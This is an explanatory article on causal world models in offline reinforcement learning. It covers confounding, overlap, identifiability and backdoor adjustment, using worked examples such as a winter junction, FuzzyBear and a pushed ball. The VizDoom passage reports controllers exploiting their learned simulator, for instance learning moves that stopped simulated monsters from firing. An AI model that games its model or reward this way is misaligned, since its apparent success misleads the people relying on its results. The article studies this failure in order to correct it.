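# Causal World Models in Reinforcement Learning: Predicting Untried Policies from Offline Data

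## What does it mean to ask a world model about a policy that was never tried?

A world model is a learned simulator of an environment that predicts what comes next, given the current situation and an action. Researchers build such models so that they can test a robot controller or a driving system inside a computer, where a crash does no harm. In many fields, the model can learn only from a log of what people or machines did in the past, such as the treatments that physicians chose or the video that cars recorded while people drove them. This makes it difficult to use the model to judge a way of acting that nobody in the log followed.

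### The vocabulary, on a winter road

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good behavior from rewards. In the terms of the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a driver approaching a junction on a winter evening is the *agent*, and everything the driver cannot change at will, including the brakes and tires, belongs to the *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state* (the car's speed, its distance from the junction and the grip of the road). The agent picks an *action*, such as braking or holding speed, and the environment returns a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. In this example, the reward is −1 for every second the trip takes and −100 for sliding out into the junction.

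A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones scaled down by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a slide three steps ahead counts as −81 instead of −100. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. The agent aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

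This scheme assumes that the state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Under that assumption the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ splits into factors, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, and $T$ gives the environment's transition probabilities. Because the policy and the environment are separate factors, replacing $\pi$ while keeping $T$ fixed gives the distribution of trajectories for a policy that no one has followed. Judging an untried policy depends on this separation, and most failures come from learning a model that differs slightly from $T$.

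Real drivers cannot see the full state. Ice and asphalt look the same under a dusting of snow. In a *partially observed* process, the agent receives only an *observation* that depends on the hidden state. The latest observation is no longer enough to act well, so a good policy also uses the history. For example, if the car slipped a little at the last bend, the road here is probably icy too.

### Fitting a model and running it

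People apply the term "world model" to very different systems, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds no consensus on what one is or what it should predict. Reinforcement learning uses the term more narrowly, often to mean a learned transition function $\hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ together with a reward predictor, according to the survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *World Models*. When the state is hidden, the model must also infer a stand-in for it from past observations and actions. The idea dates back to at least 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds. In 1990, Sutton described the Dyna architectures, which learn a world model online while planning with it.

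Fitting such a model is ordinary supervised learning. Each recorded *transition* consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, and training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the recorded next states. With only a handful of states, one could take every recorded case of a car at 50 km/h, forty meters out and braking gently, and count how often it ended up in each next state. A neural network does something similar but also interpolates between similar cases. Either way, the fitting error measures accuracy on the kinds of state and action in the record.

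To try out a policy, one starts the model in some state, lets the policy pick an action, draws a next state and reward from the model, and passes the predicted state back to the policy as though it were real. Repeating this for many steps gives an *imagined rollout*, and the average discounted return over many rollouts estimates how well the policy would do. Models with a hidden state need an extra component. In the recurrent state-space model behind Dreamer, a series of agents that learn from imagined rollouts, one component infers the hidden state from real observations during training, while another learns to predict it without the current observation. Only the second is used during imagination (*DreamTest*, 2026).

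Predicting from a model's own earlier predictions is a harder test than predicting one step from real data. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) scored four models on how well they could predict a room that an agent was revisiting. Two lost almost all of their ability to retrieve the earlier view once the session history included their own predicted frames.

### Data that can be corrected, and data that cannot

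In *online* learning, the current policy acts in the real environment, and the results are added to the training data. If a model wrongly predicts that a car on snow can stop within ten meters, a policy trained in that model brakes late and the car slides. The slide becomes training data, and refitting the model corrects the prediction. Optimistic errors tend to be found this way because the policy goes where the model predicts high reward. Pessimistic errors can last a long time even online. If the model wrongly predicts that a side road is closed, the policy never drives there, so no new data corrects the error.

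*Offline* learning removes the correction. The learner gets a fixed set of transitions produced by some *behavior policy*, and it can try its new policy in the real environment only after training ends. Often nobody can write down the behavior policy. For example, a hospital's records contain physicians' decisions but not the rule behind them.

The *dream policy* is the policy that runs inside the model. If it matches the behavior policy, the offline setting poses little risk but is also of little use, because a policy can beat the recorded behavior only by doing something different, as Levine and colleagues point out. The more the dream policy differs from the behavior policy, the more it leads to states and actions that the data barely cover. Researchers call this mismatch *distribution shift*.

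### Where the "dream" comes from

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularized the term "world model" in *World Models*, where they trained an agent inside what they called its own hallucinated dream. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits them with the first version of this approach to work at scale from raw pixels, and traces the design to an architecture Schmidhuber published in 1990.

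Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers. A recurrent, probabilistic memory network predicted the next list from the current one, the action and its own internal state. A tiny controller chose the actions. One of the two test tasks was a scenario in the shooter game VizDoom in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained the vision network and then the memory network on them. The memory network also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame, so it could fully replace the game during training. They then optimized the controller's 1,088 parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, without using the real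 game. The resulting controller survived about 900 steps in the simulation and about 1,100 in the real game, where the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard had averaged 820.

In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or made their fireballs vanish as they formed. Raising a "temperature" setting, which adds randomness to the model's predictions, made these tricks less reliable. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

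| Temperature of the dream | Steps survived in the dream | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy of random moves survived 210 steps in the real game. Someone who had only the middle column would have picked the lowest temperature and ended up with an agent slightly worse than random. Ha and Schmidhuber could choose the right temperature because they could check the results in the real game. Their data were offline in the sense that they collected them once, but choosing the temperature this way required access to the real environment, which a hospital or car maker working from a log would not have. For harder tasks they proposed returning to the real environment repeatedly for fresh data, which is online learning.

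In *Causal World Models by Unsupervised Deconfounding of Physical Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) aimed to use a buffer of offline experience, such as data collected by an exploration policy, to simulate futures that the agent had never encountered "with any given dream policy". They argued that existing world models could not do this because those models ignored hidden factors such as mass and friction, which their own method estimates from observation.

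The phrase suggests somewhat more than the formalism supports. Li and colleagues average the transition probabilities over the policy's actions and then drop the action from their notation, and the changes they study are changes to the scene, such as moving or removing an object. But the averaged transition differs between policies, and a buffer from an exploration policy directly provides only that policy's average. Computing the average for another policy still requires the effect of each separate action.

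### Three questions about one junction

What "the effect of an action" means depends on which of three questions one has in mind. Suppose dashboard cameras have recorded thousands of approaches to the junction by experienced drivers. The camera cannot tell an icy road from a dry one, but the drivers feel the difference through the steering wheel, and most of them brake early when they feel ice. Half of all approaches are icy. The other figures, invented for the example, are these:

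| Road | Drivers who brake early | Cars that stop in time if they brake early | Cars that stop in time if they brake late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icy | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Dry | 10% | 100% | 95% |

The question "What usually follows early braking?" is about observation. Nine in ten of the cars that braked early were on ice, so 73% of them stopped in time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 100%). The same calculation for the cars that braked late gives 87.5%. A bystander who wants to predict whether a passing car will stop in time should use these numbers.

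The question *What would happen if we made the car brake early?* is about *intervention*. Our choice does not affect the weather, so the road is icy half the time either way. Early braking then succeeds in 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85% of cases, and late braking in 57.5%. This reverses the order in the camera's record, where early braking succeeds 73% of the time and late braking 87.5%. A model fitted to that record will reproduce its success rates, so a dream policy that always brakes late will look excellent inside it.

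A *causal graph* shows where the difference comes from. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, with no loops. Here, arrows run from the road to the braking, from the road to the stopping, and from the braking to the stopping. The road is a *confounder* because it influences both the action and the outcome, which links them in addition to any effect the braking has. The *do-operator*, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) credits to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention. $P(\text{stop} \mid do(\text{brake early}))$ is the probability of stopping when something from outside sets the braking to early. This intervention deletes the arrow from the road to the braking and leaves the other two. The ordinary conditional probability $P(\text{stop} \mid \text{brake early})$ keeps all three arrows.

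According to *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the two quantities agree when the logged action carries no information about the world beyond what the history contains. The random play in the VizDoom experiment met this condition because random moves cannot depend on anything hidden in the game. Logs of skilled people usually don't meet it, because part of being skilled is reacting to things the log leaves out.

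One recorded car braked late and slid through the junction. Whether it would have stopped had the driver braked early is a *counterfactual* question, because it concerns a single episode whose outcome is already known. Only 10% of the cars that braked late were on ice, but late braking fails far more often there, so by Bayes' rule the chance that this car was on ice, given that it slid, is 64%. If the road was dry, early braking would certainly have worked. If it was icy, the table doesn't settle the question. It shows that 70% of cars on ice stop after early braking and that 80% slide after late braking, but no car did both, so we can't tell how many of the cars that would slide after late braking would stop after early braking. If every car that stops after late braking would also have stopped after early braking, the chance that this car would have stopped is 76%. Other assumptions about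 the overlap fit the table equally well and give a chance as high as 92%.

*WhatIf* (2026), on robotic manipulation, proves with a small example that two models can fit any record equally well yet make different predictions about what switching actions would have done in a given case. In the example, each of two actions leads to a next state drawn from the same bell curve. The two next states are always equal in one model and always exact opposites in the other, but both models give the same prediction for each action taken separately.

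Pearl's hierarchy, described in *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), ranks the three questions as rungs of a ladder. Information from a lower rung generally does not settle a question on a higher one. Estimating the expected return of a dream policy is a question on the middle rung, intervention, because each step of the rollout asks what would follow if we chose this action here. The literature often calls this question counterfactual, and Levine and colleagues use the word to mean simply "what if". *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the term more strictly. It observes that value estimates in reinforcement learning condition only on the agent's present state and a chosen action, which makes them closer to interventions, and that this is why they can be estimated from data.

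The looser usage matters in driving, where developers advertise world models that answer counterfactual questions. Zhang and colleagues note that these models receive the history and the new action but not the rest of the recorded drive. If a car pulled out of a side street later in that drive, the model has no record of it and may leave it out.

### What people do with an imagined rollout

Someone with several candidate policies can run each one in the model and compare the average returns. This use, *ranking*, requires relatively little accuracy, because the order can still be right if the estimates for every policy are off by the same amount. Testing a trained agent is a similar use. *DreamTest* generates episodes from candidate starting configurations of the environment and uses the model to predict in which of them the agent would fail.

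Researchers can also use the model to train a policy, as in the VizDoom experiment. The training algorithm tries many policies and keeps whichever scores best, so it favors policies that lead to situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward. This happened with the monsters that never fired. A model that can rank a few sensible policies may therefore be unsuitable for training a new one.

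In *planning*, the model runs while the agent acts. At each step, the planner predicts the results of several action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, observes the resulting state, and repeats the process. Model errors can still affect the search. But each predicted sequence is short and starts from a real observation, so a wrong prediction of the car's position five seconds ahead is used only until the car has moved and the planner observes it again.

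## Why can a model that fits the data well predict the wrong effect of an action?

A model fitted to the junction camera's record predicts that late braking stops more cars than early braking, although early braking stops more. For some other logs, an ordinary fit is enough to predict the effects of actions correctly.

### When an accurate fit is enough

Suppose the winter junction also had a sensor that measured the road's grip, and grip was the only thing the drivers could feel that the camera could not see. A model that receives the sensor reading can compare early and late braking on roads with the same grip, so the 50-point gap between their success rates on ice is the effect of braking early.

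Yu (2026) sets out the conditions behind this reasoning in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*. $S'(a)$ denotes the next state that would follow if someone set the action to $a$.

- *Consistency*: when the log contains action $a$, the recorded next state is $S'(a)$.
- *Exchangeability*: among cases with the same state, the choice of action carries no information about $S'(a)$. This holds if the state includes everything that both swayed the behavior policy and affects the outcome.
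- *Positivity*, or overlap: in every state of interest, the behavior policy has some chance of taking action $a$.

Together they give

$$p(s' \mid s, do(a)) = P(S'(a) = s' \mid s) = P(S'(a) = s' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, a).$$

The middle step uses exchangeability and the last uses consistency. Overlap ensures that the log contains cases from which to estimate the right-hand side.

Exchangeability holds automatically when the behavior policy is a program and the model receives all of the program's inputs. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) proves that a perfectly trained model correctly predicts the effect of any sequence of actions if it predicts every observation and feeds each one into its next prediction. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that not every hidden quantity causes trouble. For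 example, a gust of wind that no driver could anticipate makes stopping harder to predict, but it doesn't favor drivers who brake early over those who brake late.

### The bear that the model leaves out

Rezende and colleagues use a small problem called FuzzyBear to show how exchangeability fails. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly, each with probability one half. It can hug the bear or run. Hugging gives a reward of 1 for a teddy and −0.5 for a grizzly, and running gives 0. In a second version, the agent can also stay home for a reward of 0.6.

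Predicting every observation takes a lot of computation when the observations are images, so designers often build a *partial model* that skips some of them. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing agent, uses one. In FuzzyBear, a partial model predicts the final reward from the starting state and the two planned actions, leaving out the bear. Suppose the behavior policy, which did see the bear, hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. The two bears are equally likely, so nine in ten recorded hugs went to teddies, and the model predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85 for "visit, then hug". An agent that always hugs will meet a grizzly half the time and average 0.25.

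With $s_0$ for the start, $s_1$ for the bear, $a_0$ for visiting and $a_1$ for hugging, the two quantities are

$$\text{observational:}\quad p(r \mid s_0, a_0, a_1) = \sum_{s_1} \frac{p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'} p(s_1' \mid s_0, a_0)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1')}\; p(r \mid s_1, a_1)$$

$$\text{interventional:}\quad p(r \mid s_0, do(a_0), do(a_1)) = \sum_{s_1} p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\; p(r \mid s_1, a_1).$$

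They differ only in how they weight the bears. The first uses the share of each bear among recorded hugs, which depends on the behavior policy $\pi$, and the second uses the share of each bear in the forest. If $\pi$ ignores the bear, it cancels from the fraction and the formulas agree. Otherwise, the same forest yields a different model for each policy that explored it:

| Behavior policy in the forest | What it earns there | Model's prediction for "visit, then hug" |
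|---|---|---|
| Hugs every teddy and no grizzly | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hugs 90% of teddies, 10% of grizzlies | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Hugs half of each | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Hugs 10% of teddies, 90% of grizzlies | −0.175 | −0.35 |

Rezende and colleagues found across 500 randomly generated policies that the model's predictions were more optimistic when the demonstrator was better. This is a problem because people prefer to learn from logs of competent behavior.

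The 0.25 figure is too low for a real agent, which would look at the bear before deciding, as Rezende and colleagues acknowledge. But even the best forest policy, which hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies, gets an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, less than the 0.6 for staying home. The forest looks worthwhile only because the model predicts 0.85. Rezende and colleagues trained a policy entirely inside such a model, using a log in which the agent visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there with probability 0.9. The model predicted an average reward above 0.6 for this policy, but the actual average was below 0.6.

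The error starts with the second planned action. The model receives the starting state, which is all the information the behavior policy had when it entered the forest, so its estimate for the visit alone is sound. Rezende and colleagues give this as one reason why MuZero's search did surprisingly well on such problems. An exhaustive search went wrong once it looked three steps ahead, which covered the first choice, the chance meeting and the second choice. Their partial model similarly overestimated success in a 3D maze where food was placed at random on the left or the right, with its simulated walks ending in food more often than the 50% expected by chance.

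In FuzzyBear, the log records the bear, so a designer who sees the problem can put the bear back into the model. In other settings, the missing variable was never recorded. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, give the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly from early warning signs and clinical intuition that never reach the patient's record. The same gap can arise with robots, and *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) considers data from machines with better sensors than the learner will have once deployed. The recorded agent doesn't have to perform well for this to matter. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) assumes only that the agent had information the learner lacks.

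### A hidden property that lasts

The bear matters for one decision. A box's mass or a floor's friction stays the same for a whole episode, and Venkatesh and Malikopoulos allow for such a persistent hidden factor $z$. They show that fitting the log yields

$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_z p(s' \mid s, z, a)\; p(z \mid s, a),$$

where the last term is the mix of hidden factors among the recorded cases with that state and action. An operator who can sense $z$ changes the mix through the choice of action.

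In an invented example, half the boxes in a warehouse are heavy. A hard push moves a light box 40 cm and a heavy one 10 cm. A gentle push moves them 20 cm and 5 cm. The operator can feel the weight, and pushes 90% of the heavy boxes hard and 90% of the light ones gently. In the log, hard pushes move a box 13 cm on average and gentle pushes 18.5 cm, so a model that leaves out weight predicts that pushing harder moves a box less far. If every box were pushed the same way, the average would be 25 cm for hard pushes and 12.5 cm for gentle ones.

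Correcting those averages still wouldn't make the model's rollouts accurate. After three hard pushes, a real box has moved either 120 cm or 30 cm. A model that draws the weight afresh at each push, even with the right odds, will send three quarters of its simulated boxes to 60 or 90 cm, where no real box stops. The model can avoid this error by using the history, because here a single push reveals the weight. The current position alone gives some evidence of the weight, but how much depends on who did the pushing.

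### The ball whose controller was too regular

A model can receive every relevant variable and still learn the wrong effect of an action. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball at height $y$ that a controller pushes with force $a$. The ball's next height is $y' = y + a$, plus random noise. The controller tries to hold the ball near 62.5 by applying a force close to $(62.5 - y)/15$.

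Without scatter, the controller follows its formula exactly, so $y = 62.5 - 15a$ at every recorded step. Substituting this into the true rule, $y' = y + a$, gives $y' = 62.5 - 14a$, which fits the log perfectly but predicts that pushing up makes the ball go down. Because $62.5 - y - 15a$ is zero throughout the log, adding any multiple of it to the true rule leaves every fitted value unchanged. Adding it once gives the reversed rule, and adding a fifteenth of it gives $y' = (14y + 62.5)/15$, in which the force has no effect.

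| Rule | At $y = 55$, $a = 0.5$ (in the log) | At $y = 55$, $a = 1$ (never tried) |
|---|---|---|
| $y' = y + a$ (true) | 55.5 | 56 |
| $y' = 62.5 - 14a$ | 55.5 | 48.5 |
| $y' = (14y + 62.5)/15$ | 55.5 | 55.5 |

The log here lacks overlap because it contains only one force at each height, so the effect of the force can't be separated from the effect of the height that prompted it. There is no confounder, because the controller used only the height, which the model also receives. The rule a network learns from such data depends on its architecture and training. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an ordinary supervised model learned a reversed response.

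The same reversal appeared on a food-delivery platform. Its staff offered delivery workers larger allowances when too few of them were taking orders. A model fitted to the records predicted that a larger allowance would reduce the number of orders delivered, and a policy optimized in that model would cancel the allowances. Chen and colleagues attribute this to too little variation in the data. Hidden confounding may also have contributed, since staff who knew of, say, a local festival would have acted on information missing from the log.

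Recent world models show signs of a milder form, in which the model partly ignores the action. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, point out that a model trained on a narrow behavior policy can fit its data by predicting

$$T^\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a T(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

which is the usual next state under that policy, whatever action it receives. The third rule in the ball table does exactly this. In a task called Push-T, an expert pushes a block to a target position, so whenever the expert is far from the block it moves toward it. Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the model's prediction changed. In all four of their environments it changed less where the expert's goal constrained its behavior most.

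They acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove the prediction is wrong, since some actions have little effect in some places. They also built new tasks out of positions and actions that were each familiar from training but rarely occurred together. Even models that received the exact positions of all objects did much worse on new tasks that involved contact with an object, and their prediction errors were often ten to a thousand times larger. On tasks that only required moving through free space, these models planned as well as before or better. A plausible reason is that a step to the left has much the same effect anywhere in open space, so a model can learn it in one place and use it in another.

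### Why held-out data give no warning

The usual way to check a fitted model is to measure its prediction error on held-out episodes from the log. Those episodes come from the same behavior policy as the training data, so they contain the same associations.

In FuzzyBear, choosing between the two models by held-out error selects the wrong one. Among the recorded hugs, 90% gave a reward of 1 and 10% gave −0.5. Predicting 0.85 for every hug gives a mean squared error of 0.20, while predicting the true interventional value of 0.25 gives 0.56. In the ball example, held-out error can't distinguish the three rules because it is the same for all of them.

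Running the model for many steps doesn't reveal its errors if the behavior policy chooses the actions. The FuzzyBear model predicts that the demonstrator earns 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425 per visit, which is correct. The reversed rule for the ball, combined with the recorded controller, reproduces the recorded path exactly. The errors can appear when the policy changes. If the controller aims for 70 instead of 62.5, with a force of $(70 - y)/15$, the real ball rises and settles at 70, but the reversed rule predicts that it sinks and settles at −42.5.

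Chen and colleagues saw this with simulated walking and running robots. They trained models on data from a mediocre policy and tested them on data from other policies. All the methods did well on the training data, where a standard supervised model sometimes had slightly lower error than their own method. On the other policies' data, the standard model's error was much larger, and it grew as training went on. Their method did better there, but its error was still at least twice as large as on the training data. This test requires data from more than one policy, so it can't be run with a log from only one.

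### Why more of the same data does not help

Collecting more episodes reduces only the random error in an estimate. After 100 recorded hugs, the FuzzyBear model's estimate is about 0.85, with a standard error of 0.045. After 10,000 hugs, the standard error falls to 0.0045, but the estimate stays near 0.85, while the true answer is 0.25. A larger network doesn't help either, because the log's contents limit what the model can learn, a point stressed by Yu and by Rezende and colleagues.

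Two worlds can produce the same data but respond differently to an action, so a model can fit the data and still predict the wrong effect. Yu proves this with two pairs of small example worlds. In the first pair, a demonstrator sees a coin flip that the log omits, and picks action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one world the outcome always equals the action. In the other, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. Both worlds produce the same log, in which half the records show action 0 with outcome 0 and half show action 1 with outcome 1. But if someone forces action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first world and 1 only half the time in the second. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar constructions for partially observed processes that run over many steps. It also shows the converse, that the results of every intervention don't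 determine the log, because the log depends on how the demonstrator chose actions.

In Yu's other pair of worlds, nothing is hidden, but the demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 0.5 in both. Action 1 gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learner with only the log must follow the same policy in both worlds, so in at least one of them it falls short of the best action by 0.25 or more on average. Choosing between the actions by coin toss achieves that bound, while imitating the demonstrator can fall short by 0.5. A single trial of action 1 would show which world the learner is in.

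The two defects therefore require different additions to the log. For the ball, the log needs forces that differ from the controller's formula, and the size of the difference matters. Chen and colleagues added random disturbances to a controller of this kind. With disturbances of at most 0.05, almost every method they compared learned the reversed response. At that size, the predictions of the true rule and the reversed one differ by at most 0.75, which the ball's own scatter can easily hide. With disturbances of 0.2 to 1, a standard method that gives rare actions more weight recovered the right response.

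In FuzzyBear, the demonstrator sometimes hugs grizzlies and sometimes runs from teddies, so the data include every action with every type of bear. The model still predicts the wrong effect of an action because the demonstrator's choices depend on the type of bear, which the model does not receive as an input. To predict correctly, the model needs either that input, so that its predictions can be averaged over the two types in their true proportions (the backdoor adjustment), or data from a demonstrator who decides whether to hug without regard to the bear.

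Adding the missing input can also reveal that the data lacks variety. Suppose the demonstrator is perfect and never hugs a grizzly. A model without the bear as an input predicts a reward of 1 for hugging. A model with that input correctly predicts 1 for hugging a teddy, but the data contains no case of hugging a grizzly, so its prediction there depends on how the network extrapolates. This does no harm to a dream policy that also runs from grizzlies, but a training algorithm that searches for high reward will try hugging them.

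## What must the data contain for the right answer to be recoverable?

Recording the bear and varying the force on the ball are two ways to make the effect of an action *identifiable*. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) defines a causal quantity as identifiable if it can be computed from purely statistical quantities, given assumptions about how the data arose. This definition assumes unlimited data, so ten thousand records may still be too few to estimate an identifiable effect accurately.

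### Averaging over the confounder

If the log records the confounder, the usual method is *backdoor adjustment*. For an action $x$, an outcome $y$ and a recorded variable $z$,

$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[p(y \mid z, x)\big] = \sum_z p(z)\, p(y \mid z, x).$$

With the road as $z$, this is the calculation that gave 85% for early braking and 57.5% for late braking.

To be suitable for adjustment, a recorded variable must block every *backdoor path*, meaning every route in the causal graph that starts with an arrow into the action, such as braking ← road → stopping. It also must not be a consequence of the action, as the car's speed ten meters before the junction is. Comparing only early and late brakers who passed that point at the same speed would hide most of the benefit of early braking, because early braking works by lowering that speed.

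Overlap matters because the sum includes $p(y \mid z, x)$ for every $z$ that can occur. If every driver on ice braked early, the log would contain no late braking on ice, so we could not estimate the icy term from it, and that term has half the weight in the average for late braking. The dry half contributes 0.5 × 95% = 47.5%, and the icy half could contribute anything from 0 to 50%. The average could therefore be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%, but a neural network would still return a single number.

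For a dream policy that can't see $z$, the same averaging applies at each step:

$$P(s' \mid s, do(a)) = \sum_z P(s' \mid s, a, z)\, P(z \mid s), \qquad V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, do(a))\,\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The second equation defines the policy's value recursively, as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives an example in which an owner decides each period whether to keep or replace an engine. A low-mileage engine degrades with probability 0.3 or 0.7, depending on a hidden grade that is redrawn every period. The logged owners kept 25% of engines with the 0.3 grade and 75% of those with the 0.7 grade. A model fitted without the grade therefore estimates that a kept engine degrades with probability 0.6, when the true figure is 0.5. For a policy that keeps low-mileage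 engines and replaces the others, this error lowers the estimated value from 5.34 to 4.74. When simulated logs recorded the grade, averaging over it brought the estimate back to 5.36.

The adjustment takes $P(z \mid s)$ from the log, which is safe here because the grade doesn't depend on earlier decisions. A lasting factor like weight has to be part of the state, because the share of heavy boxes at each position depends on who pushed the boxes.

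### What a rare action costs

If a dataset contains 10,000 visits to one state and the behavior policy chose a certain action in 0.5% of them, it has only 50 samples of that action. If both this action and the common action chosen in the other 9,950 visits succeed about half the time, the standard error of the estimated success rate is $\sqrt{0.25/50} \approx 0.07$ for the rare action and 0.005 for the common one. Estimating the rare action equally well would take about 10,000 samples of it, which would require two million visits at the same 0.5% rate.

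A log can also contain many examples of an action but too few in some conditions to estimate its success rate precisely. For example, a log might cover 10,000 approaches to the junction, half of them icy, with drivers braking late 90% of the time on dry roads but only 0.5% of the time on ice. It would hold more than 4,500 cases of late braking, but the adjusted success rate would have a standard error of 0.04, nearly all of it because only 25 of those cases were on ice.

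Searching for the best action makes estimation errors worse because it favors actions that look good by chance. If a hundred actions each have 50 samples and a true success rate of 50%, the best-looking one will have an observed success rate of about 68%.

### Coverage along the whole route

Even good overlap at every decision doesn't guarantee that the log covers a whole policy. Suppose a drive passes five junctions, and at each one 10% of the logged drivers take the back road, while the untried policy always takes it. If every back road leads to a different area with its own next junction, only one driver in 100,000 follows the untried policy to the end, and a log of 10,000 drives probably contains none. If every back road rejoins the main road before the next junction, the log has about 1,000 examples of each step the policy needs, though probably still no complete drive that follows it.

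The *density ratio* expresses the difference:

$$w(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}, \qquad d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a).$$

Here $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the dream policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, and $d^b$ is the same share for the behavior policy. Ignoring discounting, the ratio at the fifth junction is 100,000 if the roads separate and 10 if they rejoin. The model's average one-step error along the dream policy's route equals the average logged error weighted by the ratio $w$, so it is at most the largest $w$ times the unweighted average. If the logged error averages 1%, this bound is 10% when the roads rejoin and too large to be useful when they separate.

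An older approach compares whole histories. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, weight each logged episode by the product over its steps of

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

where $h_t$ is the history and $\pi_b$ the behavior policy. This product is 100,000 in both road layouts, because it ignores the fact that the roads rejoin. In their own experiments overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps. A world model can do better by combining pieces of different episodes, but only if the state is complete. If drivers on the back road got their brakes wet and the log doesn't show it, the two kinds of car at the next junction are not in the same state after all.

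### Random, exploratory, expert and mixed data

Data collected by a random policy are free of confounding, and the policy can take any action in every state it reaches. However, it may not get far from where it starts. A walker that steps left or right by coin toss is typically about ten cells from its starting point after a hundred steps. Random play was enough in the VizDoom experiment, probably because dodging a fireball late in the game is much like dodging one early on.

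An exploratory policy that seeks out rarely visited states could get a hundred cells away in the same time. It introduces no confounding as long as the log records every input the policy used. Data from such a policy is best for a dream policy that no one has specified yet, because it keeps the largest density ratio low.

Expert data suit a dream policy that stays close to the expert, because the ratio is then near 1. For other policies the ratio can be enormous, and the logged data are often confounded as well.

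Adding some data from randomly chosen actions supplies missing actions and reduces the confounding without removing it. The table is for the original junction, with 50-50 weather, but with some of the drivers tossing a coin to decide when to brake.

| Source of the log | Stopped after braking early | Stopped after braking late |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 73% | 87.5% |
| Half experienced, half coin-tossing | 79% | 72.5% |
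| Coin-tossing only | 85% | 57.5% |

The mixed log ranks the two actions correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 27.5 points to 6.5. If the log records which drivers tossed coins, an analyst can get the exact answer from those drivers' records alone, which make up half the data. It is therefore worth recording which policy produced each episode.

### When the confounder is missing for good

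When the confounder wasn't recorded and the actions weren't randomized, other variables in the log can sometimes be used to correct for the confounding. One option is a pair of *proxies*, two noisy indicators of the confounder whose errors are unrelated. Analysts can use how often the proxies agree to estimate how unreliable each one is, then correct for the noise. According to the economics survey, a method of this kind was tested in a simulated sepsis ward where the analyst saw only part of the patients' diabetes status, and it ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of cases where ordinary estimators failed. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos use proxies to correct a learned model's predicted rewards but leave its transitions as the behavior policy's average, so its rollouts may still move between states in the wrong proportions.

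The answer may also be recoverable if the data contain an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the action and affects the outcome in no other way. The survey's example is travel time to a hospital with neonatal intensive care. Suppose babies who live nearby are admitted 30 percentage points more often and survive 3 points more often. If admission helps every baby equally and distance affects survival only through admission, then admission raises survival by 3/30, or 10 percentage points. The data can't confirm that distance has no other effect, and nearby families may differ in other respects.

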